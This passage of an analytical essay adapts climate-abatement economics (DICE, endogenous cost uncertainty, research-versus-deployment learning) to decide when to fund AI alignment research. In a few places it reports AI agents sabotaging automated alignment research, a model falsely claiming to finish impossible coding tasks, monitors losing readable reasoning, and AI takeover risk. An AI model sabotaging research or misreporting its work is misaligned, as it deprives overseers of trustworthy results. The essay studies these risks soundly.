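An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a network of decisions, chance events and final costs or benefits, joined by arrows. An arrow from the research budget to the later cost of alignment means that the budget affects the odds of each possible cost. An arrow from a test result to a decision means that the planner knows the result when deciding.

Salo and colleagues turn such diagrams into problems that ordinary optimisation software can solve. They list every path through the diagram, meaning every combination of decisions and outcomes. With budgets of 0, 10 or 20 and two possible costs, there are six paths. The modeller calculates in advance how likely each path's outcomes are, given its decisions. If the planner chooses a budget of 10, for instance, the low cost has a chance of 0.74. The software then only has to choose the decisions, which determine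 which paths are possible. Because it never has to multiply two unknown quantities, it can prove that its answer is the best available.

The method requires a short list of possible decisions and outcomes. In the example, the software would return a budget of 20 because 17.2 is not on the list, which would raise the total by only about $0.4 million. The number of paths is the more serious limitation, since ten yes-or-no decisions and ten chance events with two outcomes each give over a million paths.

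Salo and colleagues suggest grouping projects so that the model doesn't have to list every possible portfolio. In their example, a company's technology projects produce patents, which affect the chance that its product will be competitive. With 30 projects to choose from, there are about a billion possible portfolios. The diagram needs only a few ranges for the total number of patents, and separate rules connect each range to the projects that could produce it. An alignment funder could use similar ranges for the number of promising methods its grants produce.

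Herrala and colleagues shrink the problem further by calculating probabilities for small overlapping groups of points instead of whole paths. They also add research that only reveals information, such as a test. One way to do this is to insert an extra chance event between the unknown quantity and the decision. If the planner pays for the test, this event shows the true value. If not, it shows "no observation". The test then works like any other decision that changes the odds of a later event, so the same software can handle both kinds of research. In their experiments, an alternative that used switching rules produced smaller models that took significantly longer to solve.

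A model can include some decisions that can take any value, such as an amount of production. In one set of tests, limiting each of these decisions to ten random values gave 99.7 percent of the best possible result after an average of 136 seconds, while solving for them separately gave the best result in 0.18 seconds. Solving for them separately works only if they don't affect the odds. A model of alignment research could therefore allow any amount for the later spending on applying a method, but would still have to choose the research budget from a list.

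### Where the curve comes from

All these methods take the relationship between spending and odds as given. The worked example used p(R) = 1 − 0.7e^(−R/10), where the 10 was invented. If that number were above 56, meaning research was more than 5.6 times less productive, the best budget would be zero.

When data are scarce, modellers often ask experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity, often as probabilities. He warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

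In a climate example, Herrala and colleagues modeled research on power plants that burn plant material and store the carbon dioxide. For each of three levels of research effort, they used experts' estimates from an earlier study to set the chances of a low, medium or high cost of cutting emissions. The model also included research that could reveal sooner how sensitive the climate is and how much damage warming does. Research on the power plants had roughly ten times as much effect on expected costs as research on the climate and its damage. But the experts' answers varied widely, and different odds could change the size of that gap. Herrala and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration.

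An alignment funder could ask experts how likely the low cost is with no research and with $10 million of research. If everyone agrees on 30 percent for the first, and the curve has the same shape as before, the best budget depends on the second answer. The best budget is $17.2 million if that answer is 74 percent, about $10 million if it is 44 percent, and zero if it is below about 41 percent. A few percentage points can therefore decide whether any research is worth funding in the model, though the expected saving near that threshold is small, at only about $1.2 million for an answer of 44 percent.

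The shape of the curve relating research spending to the odds also matters. Suppose research achieves nothing until spending reaches $15 million, when the chance of the low cost jumps from 30 to 90 percent. Spending $15 million would reduce the total expected cost to $43 million. But an expert who knew this would answer 30 percent if asked only about $10 million, and a modeller who fitted a smooth curve to that answer would recommend no research. The funder therefore has to ask about several budgets, including ones much larger than anyone has proposed.

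A model that relies on experts' forecasts can undervalue information if the experts are overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that many forecasts of the cost and performance of technologies have been inaccurate and seriously overconfident. The true value too often fell outside the range the experts gave. In the earlier example, if the planner's experts put the chance of the low cost at 5 percent instead of 30, the perfect test's value in the model falls from $12 million to $2 million.

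Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts from experts and simple statistical models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made as of various past years, against actual costs in 2019. Some models assumed that costs fall as people install more of a technology, and others that costs fall with time. The models generally did better than the experts, but both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers cautioned that they had studied one period and a group of related technologies.

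These results don't show that alignment experts would also be too pessimistic. Energy researchers were forecasting the cost of products that already existed, while nobody knows whether some alignment methods will work at all. The statistical models are also harder to use for alignment because they need a long record of consistently measured costs, which alignment lacks. A funder therefore has to rely more on expert judgement, which was the less accurate method in the energy study.

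Some questions may have no real experts. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. An alignment researcher may be able to predict whether a training method will work on the next model, and can learn from the result. Whether anyone can predict how an extra $10 million would change the odds for systems that nobody has built is much less clear. People also couldn't fully check such a prediction later, because they will see the outcome for only one level of spending. The people who know most about the research may also depend on that funding.

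For some problems, researchers could measure part of the curve. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten known failures, and the agents received a score after every attempt, so a modeller could plot improvement against hours of work. A similar curve for small models might help predict how much the same kind of research would achieve on slightly larger ones. No such score exists yet for systems more capable than the people who evaluate them, so modellers still have to estimate that part of the curve by judgement.

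## What do climate models say about acting now to cut later costs?

Climate economists have studied a similar choice for decades. Governments can cut greenhouse gas emissions now, wait until cuts are cheaper, or pay for research that makes them cheaper. Abatement means cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Nobody knows what abatement will cost in 50 years, and that cost depends partly on what people do today.

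### The trade-off in DICE

The economist William Nordhaus developed the best-known model of this choice, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE). It is an integrated assessment model, which links an economy to a physical system to compare policies. In each ten-year period, the economy produces goods and emits carbon dioxide. The emissions raise temperatures, and warming reduces later output. An imaginary planner decides how much to consume, how much to invest and what share of emissions to prevent, to make people as well off as possible over several centuries.

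If the planner prevents a share µ of emissions, the cost as a share of total output is

c₁ × µ^2.15

In the 1999 version of DICE, c₁ starts at 0.03, so preventing 10 percent of emissions costs about 0.02 percent of output, preventing 20 percent costs 0.09 percent, and preventing all of them costs 3 percent. Because doubling a cut more than quadruples its cost, spreading cuts over time is cheaper than making them all at once. In the basic model, c₁ follows a fixed path regardless of earlier cuts, so the only benefit of an early cut is less warming.

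### Early cuts that make later ones cheaper

In a 2011 working paper, Webster and colleagues observe that people argue for early emissions cuts more because climate policy might encourage new technology, making later cuts cheaper, than because of the emissions avoided. To examine this argument, they built a version of DICE in which cutting emissions now changes the probabilities of different abatement costs later.

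They divided the model's 350 years into seven 50-year stages because a coal-fired power plant can last 30 to 50 years, and they doubted that technological breakthroughs or large policy shifts would come every decade. In each stage, the planner chooses how much to cut emissions, then learns how the cost has changed before choosing again. Only the cost of cutting emissions is uncertain in the model. They treated climate damage as known because people may take a very long time to learn how bad it will be.

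DICE sets in advance how fast c₁ changes. Webster and colleagues multiplied that rate by a random shock with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so about two-thirds of the time the rate is between 60 and 140 percent of its usual value. In 90 percent of cases, the best second-stage cut was 7 to 9 percent of emissions after a first-stage shock of 1.4, and 2 to 4 percent after a shock of 0.6. The paper's text describes c₁ as growing over time, but its printed formula makes c₁ shrink. The results fit the formula better, since a larger shock leads to deeper cuts.

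In the first experiment, the uncertainty was exogenous, meaning that the planner's choices did not affect the shocks, and greater uncertainty slightly reduced the best first-stage cut. Uncertainty can favour waiting because people can skip a later cut if it turns out to be too expensive. Suppose a tonne emitted today will do $100 of damage unless people offset it by cutting an extra tonne later. If the later cut is sure to cost $80, a cut today is worth $80, because it saves people that expense. If the later cut will cost either $20 or $140, with equal odds, the average is still $80. But people will pay the $20 and accept $100 of damage rather than pay the $140, so a cut today is worth only $60, the average of $20 and $100. With a narrower range of $60 to $100, it would still be worth $80.

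The abstract of Webster and colleagues' 2012 article reports the opposite effect, that more uncertainty about costs raises the best first-stage cut, though the effect is negligible when the uncertainty is exogenous. The effect is small in both versions, so neither makes uncertainty about future costs a strong reason to act earlier or later.

In the second experiment, abatement in one stage lowered the mean cost in the next:

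c(t) = c̄(t) × [1 − α × µ(t − 1)]

Here c̄(t) is what the cost would otherwise have been, µ(t − 1) is the share of emissions prevented in the previous stage, and α is the strength of the effect. If α is 0.5 and the planner prevents 20 percent of emissions, the mean cost in the next stage falls by 10 percent. Webster and colleagues set α to 0.2 in their main comparison, so preventing the same share would lower the mean cost by 4 percent.

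With α at 0.2, the best cut was larger in all seven stages than with exogenous uncertainty. The researchers also tried values of α from 0 to 1 and concluded that the effect need not be very strong to change the best policy. According to the 2012 abstract, decision-dependent uncertainty had a much larger effect on first-stage cuts than exogenous uncertainty, and the effect grew with the number of stages. An early cut makes the next one cheaper and so encourages a deeper cut, which makes the one after that cheaper still. The usual two-stage model includes only the first step of this process, so it underestimates the effect.

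The working paper calls the larger cuts "not surprising", because the rule lowers the average cost of abatement. The larger cuts therefore come more from that assumption than from uncertainty, and a planner who knew every future cost would also cut more under the same rule. Webster and colleagues chose α themselves and say their model is not the right tool for finding out how strong the effect really is.

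The amount of extra abatement the rule justifies also depends on when the savings arrive. Suppose cutting emissions by µ percent today costs 0.1µ² billion dollars and each percentage point avoids $2 billion of damage. The best cut is then 10 percent, where the next point costs as much as the damage it avoids. Now suppose people will spend $100 billion on abatement in the next stage and α is 0.5, so each point cut today also saves them $0.5 billion. If that saving came at once, the best cut would rise to 12.5 percent. If it comes in 50 years and the planner discounts it at 3 percent a year, it is worth $0.11 billion today, and the best cut rises to only 10.6 percent.

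### Waiting for cheaper technology or bringing it about

Economists had disagreed about this long before 2011. Some argued that technology would improve anyway, so leaving most emissions cuts until later would be cheaper. Others replied that clean technology improves largely because policy creates demand for it, so waiting would delay the improvement. Improvement that policy causes is called induced technological change.

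In its Third Assessment Report, the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, described the dispute over when to cut emissions. Michael Grubb, Minh Ha-Duong and others had found that it can be better to move some cuts from the future to the present, given how slowly energy systems change and the need to keep a low ceiling on atmospheric carbon dioxide possible. But *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (Goulder and Mathai, 2000) found that the best timing depends on how people learn.

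If research lowers the cost of emissions cuts, the planner should postpone some cuts until they are cheaper, since research can continue without them. If costs instead fall as people use the technology, known as learning by doing, there are two opposing effects. Later cuts are cheaper, which favours waiting, but costs fall only if people make early cuts, which favours acting now. Goulder and Mathai found that either effect could be larger.

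Suppose people must cut emissions by 100 tonnes over two decades, and cutting x tonnes in a decade costs x² dollars. Without learning, the cheapest plan is to cut 50 tonnes in each decade. The table shows how the cheapest plan changes under three ways of making the second decade's cuts cheaper. It leaves out the cost of the research.

| How later cuts become cheaper | Best early cut |
|---|---|
| They don't | 50 tonnes |
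| Research makes them 20% cheaper | 44 tonnes |
| Each tonne cut early makes them 0.4% cheaper | 48 tonnes |
| They become 20% cheaper only if people cut at least 55 tonnes early | 55 tonnes |

The last case could arise if a manufacturer needs a minimum number of orders before it builds an efficient factory. Most models of learning by doing have recommended more early abatement, but many treat the learning as free. The result for research also depends on which policies are available. If a government can't subsidise research directly, a high early tax on emissions can encourage companies to do the research, which again supports acting early.

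All these effects on timing may be small. In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, induced technological change hardly altered the timing of abatement. It could greatly reduce the cost of meeting a fixed climate target, but the savings were typically much smaller when the planner could also choose the target. According to a Pew report, induced technological change justifies deeper cuts overall because it makes them cheaper. Total cuts also rose in Goulder and Mathai's simulations, but generally only slightly, especially when the learning came from research.

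Popp's *ENTICE* added energy research to DICE and reached a similar result. Ignoring induced innovation overstated the welfare cost of the best carbon tax by 8.3 percent. Nearly all the benefit came from cheaper abatement, with little change in emissions or temperature. The benefit was limited mainly by failures in the market for research and the chance that energy research would displace other research. In *ENTICE-BR* (2006), Popp found that simply adding an alternative energy technology to the model improved welfare more than induced innovation did.

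Alignment may become cheaper through both use and research. OpenAI's team learned from use when it drew on its data and code from InstructGPT and cut a nine-month process to three months. Chen and colleagues' agents learned from research when they searched for training methods on small models that nobody was selling. If most of the saving comes from research, funders can obtain it before developers apply expensive methods to their products, whereas if most comes from use, somebody has to pay for those methods while they are still expensive.

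### Paying for research directly

In Webster and colleagues' model, the planner can lower later costs only by cutting emissions, but other models also let the planner fund research. Baker and Solak's *Management of Energy Technology for Sustainability* adds research on carbon capture, nuclear power and solar power to DICE, using experts' estimates of how likely each project is to succeed. The planner chooses research and abatement for the next 50 years, learns which projects worked and how much damage warming does, and then chooses abatement for the following centuries.

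A successful carbon capture project would lower the cost of cutting each further tonne of emissions by 32 to 38 percent. The table shows the experts' odds of no improvement at each level of US government spending. The last column shows the average reduction, weighted by their odds for each outcome.

| Research budget ($ million) | Chance of no improvement | Average reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
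| 52 | 41% | 19% |
| 108 | 24% | 27% |
| 319 | 17% | 29% |
| 729 | 11% | 31% |
| 961 | 10% | 32% |

The first $52 million of research spending reduces the cost of abatement by 19 percent, while raising spending from $729 million to $961 million adds only about half a percentage point. Baker and Solak concluded that governments would do better to spend too much on energy research than too little. The table suggests why, since spending too little gives up a large reduction in the cost of abatement, while spending too much loses only the extra research money. Baker and Solak warn that their results depend on their data and assumptions and may not apply elsewhere.

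Their earlier paper, *Climate change and optimal energy technology R&D policy* (2011), found that a model undervalues research unless it lets the planner adjust later emissions cuts to the results. Suppose each tonne of emissions does $80 of harm, and the cost of cutting one more tonne rises steadily from zero to $80 at 100 tonnes, so the planner cuts 100 tonnes. If research then halves the cost of every tonne, cutting the same 100 tonnes costs $2,000 less. But cutting 200 tonnes is now worthwhile, and this raises the total gain from the research to $4,000.

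Flexibility also makes it worth researching a technology that currently looks worse. *Should We Give Up After Solyndra?*, named after an American solar company that went bankrupt in 2011, models two carbon-free technologies. One is more expensive now, and research on it has less certain returns, but near-term research on it is still justified in the model. For example, suppose one technology will cost $60 per unit, and research on a second will bring its cost to either $40 or $120 with equal odds. The second will cost $80 on average, but people can use whichever is cheaper, so they will pay only $50 on average. The research is therefore worth $10 per unit, even with a 50% chance of failure.

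### A planner who doubts the odds

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) examines what a planner should do given that experts' odds can be wrong. The planner chooses how much to emit, invest in ordinary capital and spend on research. Research adds to a stock of knowledge, and the yearly chance of a breakthrough is proportional to that stock. After a breakthrough, such as practical nuclear fusion, the economy can produce goods without emitting carbon.

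At the start, the chance of a breakthrough is about 1.2 percent a year. If the stock of knowledge never grew, the chance that a breakthrough had happened would reach 50 percent after about 59 years. In a simplified version of the model, research reduces this to about 33 years.

The planner also doubts the model's odds. For each policy, the planner considers less favourable odds, with a penalty for those that differ greatly from the originals, and picks the policy that performs best under them. The table shows the results at the start of the model for three levels of concern about the odds. The social value of research is the value of a small increase in knowledge, measured in consumption.

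| Concern that the odds are wrong | Social value of research | Research as a share of output | Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 0.63% | 9.32 |
| Moderate | 4.76 | 1.44% | 9.01 |
| Strong | 7.27 | 3.34% | 8.48 |

A planner with strong concern spends over five times as much on research as a planner with none, but emits only 9 percent less. Most of the extra research spending comes from doubt about whether the research will work. Strong doubt about that alone raises the research share from 0.63 to 2.23 percent, while equally strong doubt about only the climate's response to emissions raises it to 0.64 percent.

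In the simplified version, the pessimistic odds push the median wait for a breakthrough from 33 years to 43 with moderate concern and 66 with strong concern, which makes research less attractive. But a breakthrough also ends the emissions and so removes much of the future damage the planner fears, which makes it worth more to a more fearful planner. The second effect is larger in the table, so the planner spends more on research despite the worse odds.

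In the simplified version, research spending rises from 0.75 percent of output with no concern to a peak of about 2.9 percent, then falls to 1.55 percent at the most extreme level of concern that Barnett and colleagues tried. The increase depends on assuming that a breakthrough would remove the danger almost completely. If research could only make abatement somewhat cheaper, success would leave more of the danger in place and would be worth less.

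Barnett and colleagues also consider whether to wait for better information. In their model, the planner learns how severe further damage will be at some point between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees of warming. If the planner has no doubt about the odds, the median research share is 1.57 percent just before this news and 2.21 percent just after. The range covering the middle 80 percent of cases widens from 1.3–1.8 percent to 0.6–3.3 percent. The planner therefore does substantial research before knowing how bad the problem is, then does much more or much less depending on the news.

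These figures are illustrative. Barnett and colleagues set the productivity of research so that a simpler version of their model would give spending similar to that of major American research programmes. They also take no position on how much society should worry that the odds are wrong, although the research share depends heavily on this. Their model supports early research if research can substantially raise the chance of a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that research can do so.

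### What cheaper solar panels and batteries prove

The obvious place to look for such evidence is the history of clean technology. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have become far cheaper as production has grown. Economists often describe this with an experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. If x is the total produced so far,

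cost = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b)

where c₀ is the cost when the total was x₀. Each doubling of the total reduces cost by a share 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling reduces cost by 20 percent, and ten doublings reduce it by 89 percent.

Solar panels and batteries show that the cost of a useful technology can keep falling for decades, so a planner shouldn't assume that today's price will last. But the falling costs don't prove that production was the cause. If researchers found a way to make panels 20 percent cheaper and customers responded by buying enough to double total production, the data would look the same as if the doubling had lowered the cost.

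Steady growth in production makes the causes of falling costs especially hard to separate. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 11 percent a year. A model in which cost simply falls by 11 percent a year, regardless of production, fits the same data equally well. But the two models predict different results if a government pays to double total production today. In the first, panels would immediately become 20 percent cheaper, while in the second, the purchase would have no effect on their price. The cost forecasts that Meng and colleagues tested included models of both kinds, but a model can forecast well without identifying the cause.

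Better evidence would come from a policy that suddenly raised production in one place for reasons unrelated to cost. Engineers could also trace each saving to its source, such as a new material, a larger factory or a cheaper input. Even then, learning from use would be hard to separate from learning from research, because a company with more customers has more reason to do research. Santen and Anadon's *Balancing solar PV deployment and RD&D* therefore models a planner who decides together how much solar power to build and how much research to fund.

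The α in Webster and colleagues' rule covers both kinds of learning, because cutting emissions early may lower later costs through experience or by encouraging research. If a modeller estimated α from solar panel prices alone, they would credit climate policy with every saving that occurred while it was in force, including those that would have happened anyway.

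## Where does the comparison with climate abatement fail?

A modeller can apply a climate model to AI by treating advances in capability as emissions, safety measures as abatement, and alignment research as clean-energy research. A company that builds a more capable system keeps much of the profit while others bear much of the risk, just as a power station's owner sells the electricity while everyone shares the warming. In both cases, people have to decide how much protection to buy before they know what it will cost later, and their decision can change that cost.

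Research can also stay on the wrong technology in both cases. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) restates a 2012 result by Acemoglu and colleagues. If clean technology could readily replace dirty technology but is far enough behind it, companies left to themselves keep improving dirty technology until there is an environmental disaster. A large but temporary government programme can prevent this by helping clean technology catch up.

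Once subsidies have made solar power cheaper than coal, nobody has to pay people to use it. A few years of subsidy may not do the same for alignment, because alignment doesn't replace capability in the way that solar power replaces coal. Alignment can be more like carbon capture, which adds to a coal plant's costs for as long as the plant runs. InstructGPT was closer to solar power, because customers preferred it to the unaligned model. Where an aligned system isn't the better product, research can lower the alignment tax (the extra cost of aligning a system), but somebody still has to get developers to pay it.

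### An integrated assessment model without the risk

In *Economics and AI Risk*, Siegmann (2023) suggested that AI forecasts could improve policy, as the climate-economy model DICE and estimates of the social cost of carbon (the damage done by emitting one more tonne) have improved climate policy. But she added that AI may change faster than the climate and be harder to measure and predict, and she expected much more scientific disagreement about it.

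*GATE* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is an integrated assessment model of AI. In it, spending on chips and research produces more computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and people reinvest part of that output in AI. As in DICE, an imaginary planner chooses the investments that make people best off over time. The planner can also be unsure at first how far automation will go. For example, it may think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. If AI passes 30 percent, the planner rules this out and changes its plans.

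The model tracks labour, capital, the stock of computing hardware, the largest training run, the efficiency of hardware and software, and total effective computing power. It has no measure of safety, alignment cost or the chance of a catastrophe, so it resembles DICE without the warming. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Adding doubts about automation and lower returns to research cut that share to about 15 percent. They say readers should weigh these results against the harms of AI development, which the model leaves out.

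Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional forecasts and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, thought some of its assumptions were controversial but valued explicit equations as "a starting point to argue about". Explicit equations would be useful in a model of alignment spending for the same reason. But GATE's planner learns by observing what share of tasks AI can do, and nobody can observe what share of alignment a developer has achieved.

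### No tonne of alignment

Alignment has no unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne causes about the same warming whoever emits it, so climate economists can plot the cost of abatement against the share of emissions prevented, and preventing half of the emissions avoids roughly half of the warming they would have caused.

Safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, don't supply one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* The main or only result was a pass rate in 79 percent, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. The reviewers point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

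One proposed measure of risk multiplies the share of dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test requests about self-harm and 19.4 percent about violence and extremism, a ninefold difference. By the formula, it would answer a dangerous self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a violent one about once in 650, a 140-fold difference. (The published table gives an even higher rate for violence, but that rate doesn't follow from the formula.) A modeller who used the refusal rate as the unit of safety would miss most of this difference. Even the adjusted rate doesn't account for how bad each answer is.

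*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that for complex objectives, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment even in principle. People would have to write down the true objective to measure how far a system is from it, and if they could do that, they could train the system on it. This is a good argument against a complete measure, but partial measures are still possible, such as the scores that guided Chen and colleagues' agents.

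DICE favors starting with small cuts because the first 10 percent of abatement is cheap and does some good by itself. This argument is weaker for alignment, where progress has no unit of measurement. The first tenth of the work might fix the most dangerous failures, or it might leave a system as dangerous as before. Since nobody knows which is true, the lack of a unit is no reason to spend earlier or later in general, but it does make early work on measurement more valuable.

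### Success that nobody can confirm

In Webster and colleagues' model, the planner learns after each stage how the cost of abatement has changed, then adjusts the next emissions cut. An AI developer can add up what it has spent on alignment but may not know whether the resulting system is aligned.

Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways that automated alignment research could fail. AI agents might sabotage it. Researchers might fail to find a method and know they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices, so the developer wrongly believes the research has succeeded. The cost shock in the climate model is closest to the second case, in which the planner gets bad news and can respond to it. In the third case, the planner sees a low cost and has no reason to change plans.

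Undetected errors can also build up. If each new generation of AI has a 5 percent chance of passing its safety assessment because of such an error, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is 40 percent. Errors in other sciences can also last for decades. Bowkis and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but that error put nobody in danger.

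Failures are easier to confirm than successes. If researchers give a model a coding task that they know is impossible, any claim to have finished it is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of this kind in which GPT-5.5 made such a claim 29 percent of the time. A good result is harder to interpret, because the model may be aligned or the test may have missed something. Even Chen and colleagues, whose agents improved the scores for all ten failures, did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

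Uncertainty about abatement costs can favour delay because people will see the costs later and can respond to them. This argument for waiting is weaker for AI safety if developers will never get a clear answer about which research results to rely on. But early research is also worth less in that case. Both effects favour spending early on better tests. Their net effect on the case for other early research is unclear.

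### Failures that end the experiment

Most climate damage in DICE builds up gradually. If people cut emissions too little in one decade, they can cut more in the next, at a higher price and after some extra damage. An AI system that took control from people might leave them no chance to correct the mistake later.

Growiec and Prettner discuss an "existential risk Kuznets curve", adapted from environmental economics. Pollution in a growing economy may rise at first, then fall as people become rich enough to pay for cleaner air. Similarly, humanity might respond to a growing risk of extinction by spending more on safety until the risk declines. But humanity has to survive until then. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 39 percent, however safe the world would have become afterwards.

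The possibility of an irreversible failure favours early research, because results that arrive after the failure are useless. It also favours delaying the release of a dangerous system. A developer can do both by funding research while it holds the system back.

Some AI risks are more like climate damage. Growiec and Prettner distinguish decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, in which people gradually lose control or the side effects of growth mount up. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that rare failures can add up across a society, and that AI agents trained for alignment can still do harm collectively. If agents carry out a billion tasks a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, there are 1,000 serious failures a day. People can observe such harm and respond to it, so the climate model fits it better. But if aligning each model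 would not be enough to prevent it, as the paper argues, cheaper alignment would solve only part of the problem.

### A short horizon that rivals can shorten

Webster and colleagues used 50-year stages. In AI, a forecast can change by more than a year within a few months. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. He defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

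Discounting hardly matters over a short horizon. At 3 percent a year, a dollar saved in 50 years is worth 23 cents today, while a dollar saved in two years is worth 94 cents. This strengthens the case for research that produces results quickly. But a short horizon leaves less time for one saving to lead to another. If three years remain and each project takes a year, alignment researchers can build on earlier results only twice, and projects that take five years would finish too late.

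Alignment research has no announced deadline, and no single developer controls when the deadline will come. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that some company builds a system that requires a particular alignment method. A one-year project to develop that method then has a 70 percent chance of finishing in time, and a three-year project has a 34 percent chance. Delaying the one-year project by two years also lowers its chance to 34 percent.

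Competition can leave less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, people have only half as long to use each generation for safety research before the next replaces it. A race also gives companies a reason to move people and AI agents from safety to capability work, so they may make less progress on safety in the time they have left.

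Countries are rivals in climate policy too, since each would prefer that others pay for abatement. But a country that emits 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide causes about 2 percent of the warming, whereas a developer with 2 percent of the AI market could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. A careful company therefore can't remove the risk by slowing down if others don't. A funder can still pay for methods that any developer could use, but it has to do so before it knows which developer will need them.

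### More capable systems change the research

Safety knowledge can become useless when AI changes, whereas a solar panel design that worked in 2011 still works. For example, monitoring that relies on readable reasoning would stop working if models no longer reasoned in readable text. Researchers may also solve a problem that would have gone away anyway. According to *Safetywashing*, some safety problems disappear as models become more capable, while others get worse or first appear. Bowkis and colleagues expect the number of possible misaligned strategies to grow with capability, so developers would have to test for more of them. The risk that knowledge will become useless favours later spending, but the prospect of a harder problem makes any early result that still applies more valuable.

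Advances in AI capability also help safety researchers, because a more capable model can write code, run experiments and show failures that weaker models don't have. Carbon dioxide emissions don't help engineers design solar panels, though the economic growth that produced them may help pay for the work.

Safety research can also make systems more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability. A climate planner doesn't have this problem, because fewer emissions are better, all else being equal. Holding back AI capability would also hold back some of the tools for alignment research.

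This favours leaving some research until better tools arrive, but it is a weak argument for rushing to build them. Researchers benefit from capable models and from time to study them. If companies release new models twice as fast, the tools arrive sooner, but so do the systems that people need to align.

### A cost rule for alignment

In Webster and colleagues' rule, early abatement lowers the average cost in the next stage. A version for alignment needs a term for lost knowledge and another for capability:

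c(t) = c̄(t) × [1 − α(1 − δ) × r(t − 1)] × [1 + κ × g(t)]

Here c̄(t) is what alignment would cost later if researchers did nothing and AI stayed as capable as it is now. The share of a planned research programme that people carry out early is r(t − 1), and α is the share of the later cost that the full programme would save if all its results stayed useful. Of that saving, δ is the share lost because AI has changed. The growth in capability is g(t), where 1 means that capability has doubled, and κ is the effect of that growth on the later cost. It is positive if more capable systems are harder to align, and negative if the tools they provide more than offset any added difficulty.

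Suppose alignment would cost $1,000 million later, α is 0.2, and the full programme costs $150 million. Capability doubles in every case but the last, where it grows by 110 percent because the research itself speeds up AI development. The costs in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Case | δ | κ | Later cost without the programme | Later cost with it | Saving | Worth $150 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
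| No knowledge lost and no effect of capability, as in the climate rule | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | Yes |
| Half the saving lost | 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | No |
| Half lost, and doubled capability doubles the cost | 0.5 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | Yes |
| Nothing lost, but better tools halve the cost | 0 | −0.5 | 500 | 400 | 100 | No |
| Half lost, cost rises with capability, and the research speeds up AI | 0.5 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,890 | 110 | No |

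The recommendation changes three times from one row to the next, although α stays the same. If capability has no effect on cost, the programme fails to pay for itself once it loses more than a quarter of its value. If doubled capability doubles the cost, the programme can lose up to 62.5 percent of its value and still pay for itself. A large change in AI could both make old results useless and make alignment harder. In the third case these effects cancel exactly, so a planner who considered only one of them would get the wrong answer.

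In the climate model, an early emissions cut reduces warming whether or not it makes later cuts cheaper. Research on AI systems that don't exist yet has no such immediate benefit unless it also helps with current systems. Otherwise, later savings or a lower chance of failure must justify its whole cost.

The rule leaves out the chance of failure, and including it could reverse the answer again. In the second case, the programme costs $50 million more than it saves. If a failed alignment method would do $20 billion of damage, the programme would break even if it lowered the chance of failure by a quarter of a percentage point. A funder's answer may therefore depend on a change in the risk from future systems that is too small for anyone to measure currently.

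### Climate modellers face some of the same problems

A defender of the comparison could reply that real climate policy is also more complicated than the DICE model. Ice sheets and ocean currents may have tipping points, after which damage is hard to reverse. Economists disagree about how to value lost species or human lives. Forecasters failed to predict how cheap solar panels would become. Climate economists have still built useful models and changed them as these problems became clearer.

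Some climate models do include a closing window for action. In the simulations in *Optimal carbon abatement in a stochastic equilibrium model with climate change*, waiting ten years cut the chance of stabilising the climate from 60 to 30 percent, and waiting twenty cut it to below 10 percent. Webster and colleagues left tipping points for later work, but expected their more flexible method of estimating future values to handle them well. A modeller could use similar tools to add irreversible failure, rival developers and lost knowledge to a model of alignment spending.

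The defence works for most of the differences but is weakest on measurement. Climate scientists can measure emissions and temperature even when they disagree about the damage, and each decade of data helps them correct their models. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of alignment, so their models could stay wrong for longer. The structure of a climate model is therefore a better guide to alignment than any of its numbers, including Webster and colleagues' value for α.

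| Difference from climate abatement | Which timing it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment has no common unit | Neither, except for earlier work on measurement | Nobody knows how much good a small early effort does |
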